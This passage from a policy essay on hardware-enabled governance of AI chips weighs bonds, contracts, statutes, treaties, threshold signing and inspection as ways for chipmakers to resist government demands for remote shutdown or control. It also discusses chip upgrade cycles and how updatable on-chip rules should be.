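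The invented figures from the first section show how large the bond would have to be. In one example, a vendor would lose a $20bn market by refusing. Complying would cost $0.1bn in engineering and carry a one in four chance of exposure, which would cost another $8bn. Refusal would be cheaper only if the bond exceeded $71.6bn, because a vendor that complied would expect to forfeit it only a quarter of the time. If a log made exposure certain, a bond of just over $11.9bn would be enough. In the example of a secret order to use an existing control, refusal cost only $0.2bn, so a bond above $2bn would work even with a 2 percent chance of exposure. Bonds are therefore more practical against modest demands than against a threat to a whole market, and they work far better alongside a public log.

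A contract that penalizes the vendor for breaking its promise would have to say that the vendor pays even if a government ordered the breach. Otherwise the vendor could argue that the law left it no choice, and many contracts excuse a party in that position. Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty far above the customers' likely loss. The government making the demand could forbid the payment or keep the breach secret. Even a well-written contract would only make the promise expensive to break, and a government in a security crisis may be willing to compensate the vendor.

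### Statutes and treaties

A law can bar officials from making demands that a chipmaker cannot safely refuse on its own. It has to forbid those demands outright, unlike the limiting clause in the Chip Security Act, which only governs how that act is interpreted. Even an outright ban would last only until the legislature repealed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states using flexHEGs could add protections against abuse to national laws, or even to constitutions, which are usually harder to amend than ordinary laws.

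Another country's law may bind a chipmaker more firmly than a domestic one, because the government making the demand cannot repeal it. The FTC has warned American firms against weakening security to satisfy foreign governments. If the European Union or India penalised chipmakers for adding remote shutdown functions at Washington's request, complying would cost Nvidia more. But Nvidia might stop selling in those markets rather than defy its own government.

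A treaty could give several states a share in the decision. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement they consider simple and probably workable, in which a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, so each has a veto. If the United States and China were both in the group, neither could add a rule aimed at the other. They prefer this to majority voting, which would let most members slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country. Smaller states might share a single vote, so the major powers could still agree on a rule against the interests of a company in Malaysia.

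A treaty body could also inspect the hardware. The paper suggests taking apart or testing about one chip in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, inspectors would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent, chance of picking at least one. For states that trust each other even less, the paper proposes putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. That might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

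No such treaty exists, and the authors think major governments would agree to one only if they came to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. In their model, even a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race could keep two rival powers in an agreement, if neither valued winning far more than the existing balance. These are judgements about how leaders would see the risks, which nobody can measure in advance.

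| Means of commitment | Demand it stops | Demand it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Capability left out of the chip | Using missing circuits in chips already sold | Imitating the capability in firmware |
| Permanent rules | Rewriting the rules on existing chips | Selling replacements with other rules |
| Threshold signing | Changing rules through one country's signers, if they are too few | A change that enough governments want |
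| Owner consent | Forcing an update on the owner | Making the owner accept it |
| Public firmware with witnesses | Installing a secret version | Announcing a wider control |
| Bond | A demand that costs less to refuse than to obey | A larger threat, or a government that pays the bond |
| Statute | Action by officials alone | A new law |
| Treaty | A change by one member alone | A joint change, or withdrawal |

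### The next generation of chips

Most of these arrangements protect chips that already exist. A government that cannot get a control widened on this year's chips can demand a different design for next year's. It might order the change by law, or grant export licences only for the new design. Schneier made the same point about Apple's modules. The old chips would keep their protections and the vendor would keep its promise about them, but it would sell new chips without the protections or the promise.

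The problem would reach customers soon. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. A company training leading models would have to replace its chips by then, though a hospital could keep using its old ones for longer. The vendor could push customers to upgrade sooner by ending security fixes for the older generation.

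New protections spread just as slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to the main designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years before protected chips replace unprotected ones in advanced work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

A bond could cover future models if the contract said so, and a statute or treaty could set rules for new designs. Threshold signers could help only if chipmakers also needed their approval before making a chip. Even a treaty would not bind a state permanently. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state with its own chip factories could leave by making chips without flexHEGs. They note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so withdrawal would probably be slow enough for others to react. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level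 Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for such schemes is ending, while some of the necessary mechanisms are still years away.

Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as metering computation and enforcing rules on the chip, are the least mature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes a design for slowing chips down, also notes that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a system for approving each job before a chip runs it would take two to five years. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly funded, open research programme on verification hardware.

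### Rules that are too rigid to repair

Firmware flaws are common, and a rule that nobody can change may contain one. Petrie and Aarne regard this as a major drawback of permanent fallback rules, because nobody could fix a security hole in them without the owners' cooperation. The people who wrote a permanent rule would be as unable to change it as a hostile government, even if a mistake in it shut down hospital computers.

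Supporters of flexHEGs also argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. A limit on training computation that looks sensible in 2027 might be pointless by 2029 if developers can then build the same model with a tenth of the computation. It might also block harmless research. Petrie and colleagues want updatable rules so that governments can respond to new risks without negotiating a new treaty each time, and so that outdated rules do not accumulate. Davidad would allow updates as often as every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency.

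The argument for allowing updates is persuasive, since anyone writing permanent rules in 2020 would have foreseen little of what AI chips do now, but it does not justify making every part of the system equally easy to change. Ten minutes is enough to collect signatures from five countries, but not to examine a file for a hidden weakness. Signers who must act that fast will mostly be trusting whoever wrote the update, so the signature threshold will protect customers much less than it appears to.

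A compromise is to require more signatures for more dangerous changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range, and a supermajority for replacing the whole system. A chipmaker could go further and require every signer's approval, plus a public waiting period, for any update that lets a chip report new kinds of data or disable itself. Unless a supermajority renewed them, emergency rules could expire after a few days, and the chip would return to its previous rules instead of shutting down. Ordinary security fixes would need fewer signatures, but somebody would still have to check that a file labelled as a fix contained nothing else.

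A location check has little need for rapid rule changes, because it only has to establish roughly where a chip is, and national borders rarely change. A chipmaker could reasonably fix that purpose for the life of the chip, let the owner decide when to send a report, and allow updates to repair the code. A system that must recognise dangerous training runs would need frequent rule changes, so chip owners would have to trust the signers far more.
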